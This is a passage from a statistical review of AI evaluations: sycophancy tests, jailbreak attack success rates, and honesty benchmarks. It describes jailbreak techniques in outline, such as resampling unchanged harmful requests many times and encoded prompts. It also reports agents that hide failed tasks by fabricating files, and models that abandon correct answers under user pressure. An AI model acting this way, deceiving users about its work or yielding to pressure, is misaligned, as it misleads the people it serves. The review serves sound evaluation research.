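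The choice of items can change a sycophancy score even when the model's behavior on each item stays the same. This is a particular problem when evaluators keep only initially correct answers, because two versions of a model are correct on different items. Suppose a model first answers 40 questions correctly and gives up four of those answers under pressure, or 10%. After more training, it answers the same 40 correctly, plus 20 new ones. It gives up the same four answers and eight of the new ones, or 20% of the 60. The score has doubled, even though the model's behavior on the original 40 questions has not changed.

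The simplest remedy is to compare the versions only on questions that both answered correctly at first. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) goes further by measuring how strongly the model prefers its first answer to the one the user suggests, sorting the questions into five groups by the strength of that preference, and comparing the effects of different suggestions within each group.

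#### Very few flips

GPT-6 Astra, the eleventh model, changed its verdict in two of 24,000 replays of its first answers. Both changes followed the question "Are you sure?" in the open answer format, which had 480 replays with that question and 480 without it. Comparing two changes with none gives an exact p-value of 0.5.

Huang and Zhang also tested whether this model keeps its verdicts more often when it can see its earlier private reasoning. They replayed the six stories on which it was least certain. The model changed its verdict in eight of 360 replies without the reasoning and in none with it. The bootstrap interval for the difference, −4.2 to −0.6 points, excludes zero. But the eight changes came from only three stories, and three items moving in the same direction have an exact p-value of 0.25, so Huang and Zhang leave the question open. As in the simulations by Arawjo, bootstrap intervals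 are too narrow when only a few items change.

#### When there is a right answer

The counter-tracking items have correct answers, so changing an answer can be good or bad. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points after an opposing opinion and 65 after a mild dispute. It often did so by working through the problem again. The share of its replies that showed calculations rose from 15% in the control to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite lines.

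Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite after an opposing opinion, abandoning right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. When it showed no new work, it switched answers 98% of the time. A single flip rate after pushback would count Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's abandoned right answers as the same behavior.

### The gap that SycEval reported

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of objection. An in-context objection follows the model's answer, as in the tests above. A preemptive objection comes with the question in a new conversation. The study tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions, using four strengths of objection, from a plain contradiction to one with a made-up citation.

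On the mathematics questions, the models were sycophantic in 61.75% of cases with preemptive objections and 56.52% with in-context ones. Fanous and colleagues attributed the 5.23-point gap to timing and reported a z-statistic of 5.87, which corresponds to a p-value far below 0.001. They found no significant gap on the medical questions.

The paper used an unpaired two-proportion z-test. Its counts imply about 4,552 responses per arm, from 1,138 question-model combinations with four objections each. With those numbers, the z-statistic should be about 5.1, which still gives a very small p-value.

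Ignoring the shared questions has two opposite effects on the standard error. Counting four responses to one question as four independent results makes the standard error too small. Fanous and colleagues report that sycophantic behavior persisted at a rate of 78.5%, which suggests that responses to the same question were much alike. If all four always agreed, the standard error would double and the z-statistic would fall to about 2.5. It would fall further if the three models also tended to give in on the same questions. But treating the two arms as unpaired usually makes the standard error too large. Fanous and colleagues did not publish each question's results in both arms, so readers cannot work out which effect is larger.

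*FIGS* (2026), a later sycophancy test, points out that SycEval also counts every change in correctness as sycophancy. A model that corrects a mistake after an objection raises the overall rate as much as one that abandons a correct answer. Fanous and colleagues report the two separately, as "progressive" and "regressive" sycophancy, but the 5.23-point gap combines them.

### Timing or naming?

Gupta and colleagues found a more basic problem in SycEval's prompts. At the two lowest strengths, the in-context and preemptive objections differ not only in timing but also in whether they name an answer. In the weakest in-context objection, the user says the model is wrong and asks if it is sure, without suggesting another answer, whereas in the preemptive version the user asks why a particular answer is right. The second strength adds only a claim of expertise. At the two highest strengths, both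 versions name an answer.

Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, in which an objection comes after the model's answer and also names an alternative. They ran all three versions on new data with three small open models, rather than reanalyzing SycEval's responses from the commercial models. For two of the models, they also ran SycEval's questions and objections in free-form conversations, with another language model as judge.

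They ran each item 20 times per condition and recorded how often the model's final answer matched the one the user named. When the user named no answer, they counted matches with the answer the user would have named. They compared conditions item by item with the signed-rank test. Positive numbers in the second and last columns mean the model followed the user more often when the objection came first.

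| Model and format | Both differences, as in SycEval | Naming alone | Timing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, multiple choice | +31.4 points | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, multiple choice | +34.4 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, free-form | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 |

Apart from rounding, the second column is the sum of the other two. It is positive in every row, which agrees with SycEval. But when both objections name an answer, the effect of timing reverses in three of the five rows, and it is not significant in the last row. The effect of naming an answer also varied as the prompts suggest it should. In Llama's free-form results, naming added 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weakest strengths, but only about 5 at the two highest, where the original objection already names an answer.

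In the row for Llama's free-form answers, SycEval's comparison gives a difference of +12.4 points (p = 0.000005), while the comparison of timing alone gives −14.4 points (p = 0.0000001). Both use the same items and the same paired test, yet an evaluator who ran only the first would draw the wrong conclusion about timing. Pairing cancels differences between questions, but not a difference between the prompts that is the same for every question. That difference stands out more because pairing reduces the other noise, and adding questions would only lower the p-value further.

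The audit's own measure also needs care. A model that abandons a correct answer for some third option has given in, but Gupta and colleagues' main measure does not count it. Their separate figures for Llama on multiple-choice questions avoid this problem:

| Objection | Gave up a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer, none named | 29.3% | 44.2% |
| After the answer, one named | 59.2% | 96.0% |
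| Before the answer, one named | 22.7% | 73.7% |

Naming an answer still has a large effect. But the model gave up slightly fewer correct answers with SycEval's preemptive objection than with its in-context one. The preemptive objection's higher combined rate came entirely from corrections of wrong answers, which few people would call sycophancy.

The audit also does not fully isolate the effect of timing. With a preemptive objection, the model cannot see its first answer, so it has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Huang and Zhang's control runs suggest that the missing answer alone could produce more changes. To measure how many, each arm would need its own rerun without the objection.

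SycEval's original gap pools all four strengths, only two of which have the naming problem. Gupta and colleagues do not claim to know how much of the 5.23 points comes from naming, which could account for the whole gap or more. Both formats are still in use. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, uses eight objections per question, four in each format.

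Gupta and colleagues found a second problem, which is that results can depend on where the answer-format instruction appears. On 36 multiple-choice items, moving the instruction from the objection to the question raised the share of abandoned answers by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5 3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3 4B (p = 0.006 for the difference between the models). This result is less secure than the one about naming because it remains significant after correction for six main tests but not for all 41 comparisons in the study, and because the instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions.

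A cleaner test in the free-form conversations changed only the position of the formatting instruction. Moving it lowered the rate at which Llama followed the user by 5.1 points, while an equivalence test ruled out an effect of 4.5 points or more on Qwen3. A benchmark with a single fixed prompt could therefore rank two models differently depending on where the formatting instruction appears.

### Near-equal rates and an odds ratio of 0.30

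In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) compared different kinds of pushback on the same questions. They gave eight open models 568 trivia questions and objected to the answers in four ways. Simple pushback says the answer seems wrong, and emotional pushback expresses distress or disappointment. Of the other two kinds, one appeals to authority and the other to what other people think.

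The study compared emotional and simple pushback on questions that the model had first answered correctly. McNemar's test is valid despite this filter because both kinds of pushback start from the same correct answers. In the test, *b* is the number of questions on which only emotional pushback led the model to commit to a wrong answer, and *c* is the number on which only simple pushback did. The odds ratio for paired data is *b*/*c*, so a value below 1 means that simple pushback led to more wrong answers. The p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

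| Model | Questions | *b* | *c* | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 325 | 15 | 49 | 0.31 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 339 | 10 | 33 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 227 | 30 | 35 | 0.86 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 239 | 45 | 19 | 2.37 | 0.006 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the overall rates are misleading for Qwen2.5 14B, a model they added after registering their plan and treat as exploratory. The two kinds of pushback "destabilised" this model at almost the same overall rates, 19.5% and 18.8%, yet the paired test gave an odds ratio of 0.30.

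However, pairing cannot explain the mismatch between the flip counts and the near-equal overall rates. With 10 and 33 flips in opposite directions on the same 339 questions, the overall rates must differ by 6.8 points (Bonett-Price interval 3.0 to 10.5). A gap of 0.7 points would be only two or three questions. The near-equal rates must describe a different outcome or a different set of questions. Most likely they also include conversations in which the model withdrew its answer without giving another.

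Aamir and Bin Adil show elsewhere that this choice can reverse a result. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the odds ratio is 0.41 if only wrong answers count and 1.47 if withdrawn answers count too, though the second figure is not significant. Depending on the model, between 50% and 99% of the responses that the judge had labeled as withdrawn answers were really objections to what the user had said. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends.

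The odds ratio also makes the effect seem larger than it is for most questions. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the flips, so readers also need the 6.8-point difference to know how often the kind of pushback matters. Because the study did not include a neutral request to answer again, it can compare the two kinds of pushback but cannot show how many wrong answers either one caused.

The study's comparison of damage and repair has a similar problem. Aamir and Bin Adil divide the share of correct answers that pushback spoiled by the share of wrong answers that it repaired. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, these shares are 17.9% and 3.6%, a ratio of 5.0, which they describe as pushback destroying more correct answers than it repairs. But the two percentages have different denominators. The model answered only about 70 of the 568 questions correctly, so pushback would spoil about 12 correct answers. If the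 repair rate held for all the other questions, pushback would repair about 18. For the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the ratio is 0.7 because the model gave up a smaller share of its correct answers and repaired a larger share of its wrong ones.

The result for Llama 3.2 1B corrects an earlier finding by the same researchers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used one sentence for each kind of pushback and found an odds ratio of 4.0 for this model, which suggested that emotional pushback was much more harmful. With five wordings of each kind, the counts were 30 and 35 and the effect disappeared. The first test compared only two sentences across many questions, so adding more questions could not have shown whether other wordings would have the same effect.

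## Jailbreak success rates on 100 to 520 prompts

Researchers who test jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer a judge counts as harmful. They compare these rates to rank attacks, to show that a defense works, or to argue that one model is safer than another. The public test sets are small. AdvBench has 520 requests, HarmBench has 400, and StrongREJECT has 313. Many papers use 100 or fewer. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that only about 5% of the jailbreak papers it covered statistically tested the variation in success rates.

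### Two attacks on one model

In an invented example, a researcher tries two attacks on the same model with the same 100 requests. Attack A succeeds on 60 and attack B on 50.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 40 | 20 (*b*) |
| **A fails** | 10 (*c*) | 30 |

The exact p-value is 0.099, so the researcher can't yet say that A is the stronger attack. The table also shows that at least one of the attacks succeeded on 70 requests, a number that can't be calculated from the two success rates alone. If A had succeeded on every request that B did, B would add nothing for an attacker who already had A.

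*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) recommends reporting this combined coverage whenever an attack comes in several versions, along with each version's rate, the best rate and the mean. The best rate is biased upward. If three versions each have a true success rate of 50% and their outcomes are independent, the best observed rate on 100 requests will average about 54% by chance.

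### One model before and after a defense

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) includes a paired comparison of this kind. Its researchers sent 100 encoded requests to a defended model twice, once as text alone and once with a decoy image. For one type of encoding, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 52% to 28%, with an exact McNemar p-value of 0.000003. The paper's results list only the rates and the p-value, but the net change is 24 requests, and 26 flips against 2 is the only split with that difference that gives this p-value. The whole table follows:

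| | Succeeds with decoy | Fails with decoy |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds as text** | 26 | 26 (*b*) |
| **Fails as text** | 2 (*c*) | 46 |

An unpaired test would give a p-value of 0.0005. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), which has the same design, reports a fall from 56% to 41% for the same model and type of encoding. Its p-value of 0.006 implies that 21 prompts changed from success to failure and 6 changed the other way. The falls of 24 and 15 points differ by 9 points, with a standard error of about 6.8, so chance could explain the difference.

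Even when a paper reports no paired p-value, readers can put limits on how many prompts changed outcome. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) ran 100 prompts on six models with and without various defenses, but compared the results with unpaired tests. With one defense, the success rate rose from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4 (p = 0.03) and fell from 56% to 49% on IBM's Granite 4.1 (p = 0.32).

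On Phi-4, between 0 and 24 prompts could have flipped from success to failure, and the number that flipped the other way was 14 higher. The exact paired p-value is therefore between 0.0001 and 0.10. It is below 0.05 if at most 15 prompts flipped toward failure, which is about the number expected if the two runs were unrelated. Since the same prompts usually succeed in both runs, a paired test would probably find the rise significant. But this rise was the largest of 30 such comparisons, and a p-value of 0.03 is unremarkable among 30 tests. On Granite, the fall is significant only if at most one prompt flipped toward success.

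Pratap and colleagues also report that 11 of the 30 success rates were higher with a defense than without one. Seven of the 11 were for models that started at 0%, where the rate could not fall. One of the defenses is a filter that blocks some prompts and passes the rest unchanged, so it cannot make a model more compliant. Yet the success rate on Google's Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with this filter. Run-to-run variation, judging errors or some other difference between the runs must have caused that rise, and could have caused other changes of that size.

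### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers have to say what counts as success, which harmful requests they care about, and what the attacker may do, including how many tries are allowed.

On this view, comparing two success rates is meaningful only if two conditions hold. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own probability. They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Even a highly statistically significant difference would be weak evidence about which treatment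 is better.

They found such a comparison in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an established one. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and scored the one most likely to count as harmful, but they scored only a single response with the established method. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of at least one success in 392 tries. Testing more requests would not have made the rates comparable, because one measures success in 392 tries and the other measures success in a single try.

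### One try and the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra tries. They used its original 100 requests, two versions of the Llama 2 chat model, and the same 49 combinations of sampling settings, but generated 49 responses to each request under every combination, or 240,100 responses per model. They could then calculate each combination's success rate for a single try and for the best of 49.

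On the larger model, the one-try rate stayed at about 20% under all but the highest-temperature settings. The best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, some requests that had almost always succeeded did so less often, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly canceled out in the one-try rate, but they raised the best-of-49 rate because a small chance per try can be enough for one success in 49 tries.

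An invented set of 100 requests shows how far the two rates can diverge:

| Chance of success per try | One try | Best of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on 20 requests, 0% on the other 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 50% on 40 requests, 0% on the other 60 | 20% | 40% |
| 20% on all 100 requests | 20% | nearly 100% |

A researcher who knows only the one-try rate therefore can't calculate the best-of-49 rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few tries at each request to estimate how the chance of success varies between requests. It assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and uses the fitted curve to predict the success rate with more tries. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter score that counts a request only if every try succeeds. If a request has a 50% chance of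 success per try, at least one of five tries succeeds 97% of the time, and all five succeed 3% of the time.

Repeating an unchanged request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unchanged, to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. Their baseline for unchanged requests was 31%, but it allowed only one try per request. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable.

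The right baseline for a best-of-50 attack is the unchanged request with 50 tries, which serves the same purpose as the neutral request in a sycophancy test. A researcher can then fill in a paired table and count the requests that succeed only with the attack.

Best-of-many scoring also changes how noisy the comparison is. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, two identical one-try tests disagree on it about 2% of the time. With 50 tries, its chance of at least one success is 39.5%, and two identical tests disagree 48% of the time. For a request with a 20% chance per try, disagreement instead falls from 32% to almost zero. Researchers therefore can't use the flip rate from a one-try pilot to decide how many requests a best-of-50 test needs.

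### Unchanged requests that scored 100% and 50%

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues published a similar experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) and scored it in three ways. They sent each of 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 100 times, using the default temperature of a popular program for running models. With one response per request, all three scoring rules had given a success rate of 0%.

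| Scoring rule | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model applying the StrongREJECT criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

The first rule counts a response as a success if it contains no apology, refusal or similar phrase, even if the text is incoherent. The 100% figure means only that every request got at least one such response. The Qwen3 judge also evaluates whether the answer is specific and convincing.

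Even a good judge makes more mistakes when it reads more responses. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will report a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 tries even if none succeeded. The gap between 50% and 42% is four requests. If the informal reading is correct, a false-positive rate of 0.15% per response would produce four false successes among the other 29 requests. A check of 100 individual responses would almost certainly miss an error rate that low.

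The rise from 0% is still large under the stricter rule. The model refused all 50 requests the first time, but for 25 of them it gave at least one answer that this judge counted as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, but they do not establish how much of the increase comes from incoherent responses that the judge wrongly counts as harmful.

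The scoring rule also changed the ranking in their main experiment, which covered eight attacks on three models. One attack ranked first under the refusal-phrase rule, with 144 successes in 150 cases, and last under the Qwen3 judge, with four. The researchers read the selected responses from one model and found that 31 of 50 only restated the request in English.

Another ranking reversed when the number of tries changed. On Vicuna, an older open model, an attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests and a rewriting attack on 64%. After Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception more tries and the rewriting attack fewer, the rates were 66% and 16%. They ran each version once and don't claim statistical significance. But with 16 and 32 successes on the same 50 requests, the exact paired p-value is at most 0.029 however the successes overlap, and the maximum p-value for the reversed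 gap is even lower. Chance in the choice of requests is therefore a poor explanation for the reversal. The rewriting attack also ran fewer separate searches after the change, so the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone.

### When the judge's errors differ

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judging errors on a one-try success rate. If the judge correctly flags a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, then

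expected success rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In their example, an attack really succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge flags 90% of successes and 30% of failures on the first model, but 76% and 16% on the second, so the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Pairing does not remove this 14-point gap.

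Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a GPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, in a human audit, judges did no better on average than a coin toss on the unusual responses that attacks produce. It suggests that judging errors explain part of the reported gains from best-of-many attacks. Under the formula, a judge whose TPR equals its FPR would give every attack the same expected success rate, whatever the true rate.

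A faulty set of requests can bias the result in the same way. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded on more than 80% of forbidden political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. They concluded that answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, that it clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline.

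### Noise from data, code and judges

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate. They also found papers that used subsets of only 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, often without explaining how they were chosen.

That interval describes a single success rate. For two attacks with similar success rates on the same 150 requests, the margin of error for the difference between the rates would be about 5 percentage points if the attacks had different outcomes on 10% of the requests, and about 11 points if they had different outcomes on half.

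Small differences in software can have large effects on measured success rates. Beyer and colleagues ran a widely used attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests and several reasonable versions of the code. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as conversation formatting and the model's numerical precision. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, reduced it to 47%. In a test on Llama 2, mishandling a single invisible space lowered the rate from 91% to 63%. A researcher who compares a new attack with a published figure for an old one could mistake any of these differences for progress.

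In the judging stage, two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT model, both scored 5,269,564 responses from 25 models. The gap between the two success rates varied by attack and by model, reaching 25 points for one attack and 24 points for one model. The study had no human labels for these responses, so the results don't show which judge was more accurate.

#### A disputed comparison of two models

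OpenAI researchers had reported that their o1 model was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Beyer and colleagues also reanalyzed this comparison, reading approximate counts off a published chart and running unpaired z-tests.

Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test would be more appropriate, though the counts again limit what it could show. In the table, "opposite flips" are prompts on which only Claude behaved correctly.

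| Test | Correct, o1 and Claude | Unpaired p | Possible exact paired p | Opposite flips allowed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 and 247 of 313 | 0.004 | below 0.0001 to 0.01 | any possible number |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | about 288 and 282 of 313 | 0.38 | 0.03 to 0.50 | 0 |
| XSTest | 232 and 222 of 250 | 0.12 | 0.002 to 0.18 | 5 |

The first two rows support Beyer and colleagues' main point about judging. The automated judge underestimated refusals more for Claude than for o1, and most of the difference between the models disappeared with human labels, which a paired test of the automated scores could not have revealed.

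The last row is less clear. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the public test sets alone can't support the claim, because the XSTest difference was not significant. That may be because the test was unpaired. In a paired test, the difference is significant if Claude alone was right on five prompts or fewer. OpenAI's researchers also had larger internal test sets, and Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's overall findings.

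Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model calls per request, and that 50 requests can be enough to demonstrate a large effect. Small sets become a problem when both success rates are close to zero.

### Halving a 1% failure rate

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of the requests in a set like AdvBench, and a developer hopes that new training will halve this to 0.5%. On 520 requests, the old model is expected to fail 5.2 times and the new one 2.6 times. If the training causes no new failures, fewer than three requests are expected to flip. The exact two-sided test needs at least six flips, so a typical result can't be significant.

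A set of 520 requests will occasionally contain more failures than expected, so the power is slightly above zero. Kaur calculated much higher power, 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for the 400 requests of HarmBench, from 8,000 simulations of an unpaired, one-sided z-test at the 0.05 level. The simulations assumed independent prompts and the same fall from 1% to 0.5%. Summing the probabilities of all possible results gives slightly higher values, 23.4% and 19.5%. The next table compares tests on 520 requests, and its paired rows assume that the new model has no new failures.

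| Test | Smallest significant result with no failures after | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired z-test, one-sided | 3 to 0 | 23% |
| Unpaired z-test, two-sided | 4 to 0 | 13% |
| Paired mid-p, one-sided | 4 to 0 | 26% |
| Paired mid-p, two-sided | 5 to 0 | 12% |
| Paired exact, one-sided | 5 to 0 | 12% |
| Paired exact, two-sided | 6 to 0 | 5% |

The difference between 23% and 5% therefore comes from testing in only one direction and using a less conservative test, and has little to do with pairing. A one-sided test is reasonable if the developer commits to it in advance and would treat a rise in failures the same way as no change. It would be a strange choice for a safety evaluation, where a rise matters at least as much as a fall.

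The developer would need 1,200 requests to expect six removed failures, and the exact test would then have only about 55% power. To reach 80% power, the exact test needs about 1,580 requests and the two-sided mid-p test needs about 1,340. Kaur gives 3,679 requests per model for the one-sided unpaired test and 4,670 for the two-sided version.

The saving from pairing depends on the assumption that the new model fails only where the old one did. If the two models' failures are unrelated, Connor's formula gives about 4,700 requests, about the same as for the unpaired test. The failures could easily be unrelated when each is a rare accident that might have occurred on any request.

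Repeated tries can also reduce the number of requests needed. If every request has a 1% chance of failure per response before training and a 0.5% chance after, then with 50 tries per request the model will fail at least once on 39.5% of requests before training and 22.2% after. About 113 requests would be enough to detect that difference with 80% power. The developer would still have to generate 5,650 responses from each model, so this method reduces the work of writing requests but not of running them. If the model instead fails every time on 1% of requests and never on the rest, the extra tries add no information.

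### What zero failures show

A test too small to compare two low failure rates can still limit how high one of them is. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures on N independent requests is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this probability is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 520 this is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests. Dividing 3 by N gives nearly the same answer and is easy to do mentally.

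| Requests, no failures | 95% upper bound | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 313 | 0.95% | 4% | 73% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | practically zero | 12% |

Kaur uses such calculations to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A result of no failures in 520 requests is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so someone who had considered the two rates equally probable should strongly favor the lower one. Even a single failure in 520 would favor it by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average.

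The argument weakens quickly as failures become rarer. Seeing no failures in 520 requests is only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. A developer would need 138 requests without a failure to double the odds in favor of 0.5% over 1%, but 1,386 to double the odds in favor of 0.05% over 0.1%. The number needed grows tenfold each time both rates fall tenfold. Kaur concludes that for the rarest and most catastrophic failures, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

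How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. The regulator would want the odds to shift by a factor of 100, which takes 915 requests even at a rate of 1%. AdvBench provides useful evidence but is too small for that.

The same reasoning applies to attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, since each attempt depends on the last. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9. If it would also break 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. How reassuring a failed campaign should be therefore depends on its success rates against both unsafe and acceptable models.

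The upper bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound for no observed failures in 520 requests doubles to about 1.15%. And the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. But most real users are not attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would make a better comparison.

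## Honesty scores before and after an intervention

A false statement can be a lie or a mistake, so a test of honesty has to specify which it counts. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, scores whether an answer is true, so a model that sincerely repeats a misconception fails. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead compares what a model asserts with what it believes. The test pressures the model to make a false claim, for example in a press statement, and then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a statement that contradicts that belief counts as a lie.

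A rise in truthfulness is weak evidence of a rise in honesty. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

MASK also has a third outcome, in which the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. Its main score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasion counts in the model's favor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples, but no model was explicitly honest on more than 46%, so Claude must have evaded or had no consistent belief on at least 27%. An intervention that turned lies into evasions would raise the main score without changing the share of explicitly honest answers.

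### Steering an agent away from deception

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct the flips. The researchers gave an agent built on Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete, for instance because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. A run was honest if the agent reported the problem and deceptive if the agent hid the problem, such as by fabricating the file. The test measures honesty about the agent's own work, not about general knowledge.

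The intervention was activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it writes. The vector here was the average difference between honest and deceptive training runs. A detector chose 264 of the 500 test runs for steering, and the other 236 continued unmodified. The published figures give this table:

| | Honest after | Deceptive after | Invalid after |
|---|---|---|---|
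| **Honest before** | 237 | 13 (*c*) | 0 |
| **Deceptive before** | 121 (*b*) | 122 | 7 |

The honest rate rose from 50.0% to 71.6%, a net change of 21.6 points (Bonett-Price interval 17.4 to 25.7, p far below 0.0001). Li and colleagues chose the steering strength by its results on these same 500 runs, which inflates the estimate somewhat. With a standard error of 2.1 points, picking the best of five equally effective strengths would add at most about 2.5 points on average, so this selection cannot explain the effect.

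The starting rate of 50% is a bigger problem, because the researchers deliberately chose 250 honest and 250 deceptive runs. Steering made 48.4% of the deceptive runs honest and 5.2% of the honest runs deceptive. If a deployed agent were deceptive in 100 out of 1,000 runs, the same conversion rates would make about 48 deceptive runs honest and 47 honest runs deceptive, so the total number of honest runs would barely change.

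### Refusing orders to lie

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) rescaled 4% of the weights in each matrix of the model, choosing those whose inputs increased most in activity when a prompt asked for false answers. In the main tests, prompts order the model to lie, and an answer counts as honest if it agrees with what the unedited model said when asked plainly. Because these reference answers are fixed beforehand, every method is scored on the same items, and an edit that damaged the model's knowledge would lower its honesty score.

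On LIARS' BENCH, an edit to Llama 3.1 8B raised its honest rate from 31.0% to 87.7%. An instruction to be truthful raised it to 66.7% and activation steering to 83.3%, so the edit's lead over the best alternative was only 4.4 points. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues computed paired bootstrap intervals for such leads, using three sampled answers per item, and found a significant lead on three of five models. For Qwen2.5 3B the lead was 1.7 points, equivalent to fewer than five of the roughly 270 items in the test half.

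The reported average honest rate on this test is 84.9%, but the five rates in the paper's table average 87.2%, so the individual comparisons are safer to quote. The edit also made four models 8 to 29 points less willing to write false statements for legitimate purposes such as fiction, and it had no effect on lying when the prompt rewarded it but did not order it. Much of the score therefore measures whether a model disobeys instructions to write false statements.

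### Results that give only the rates

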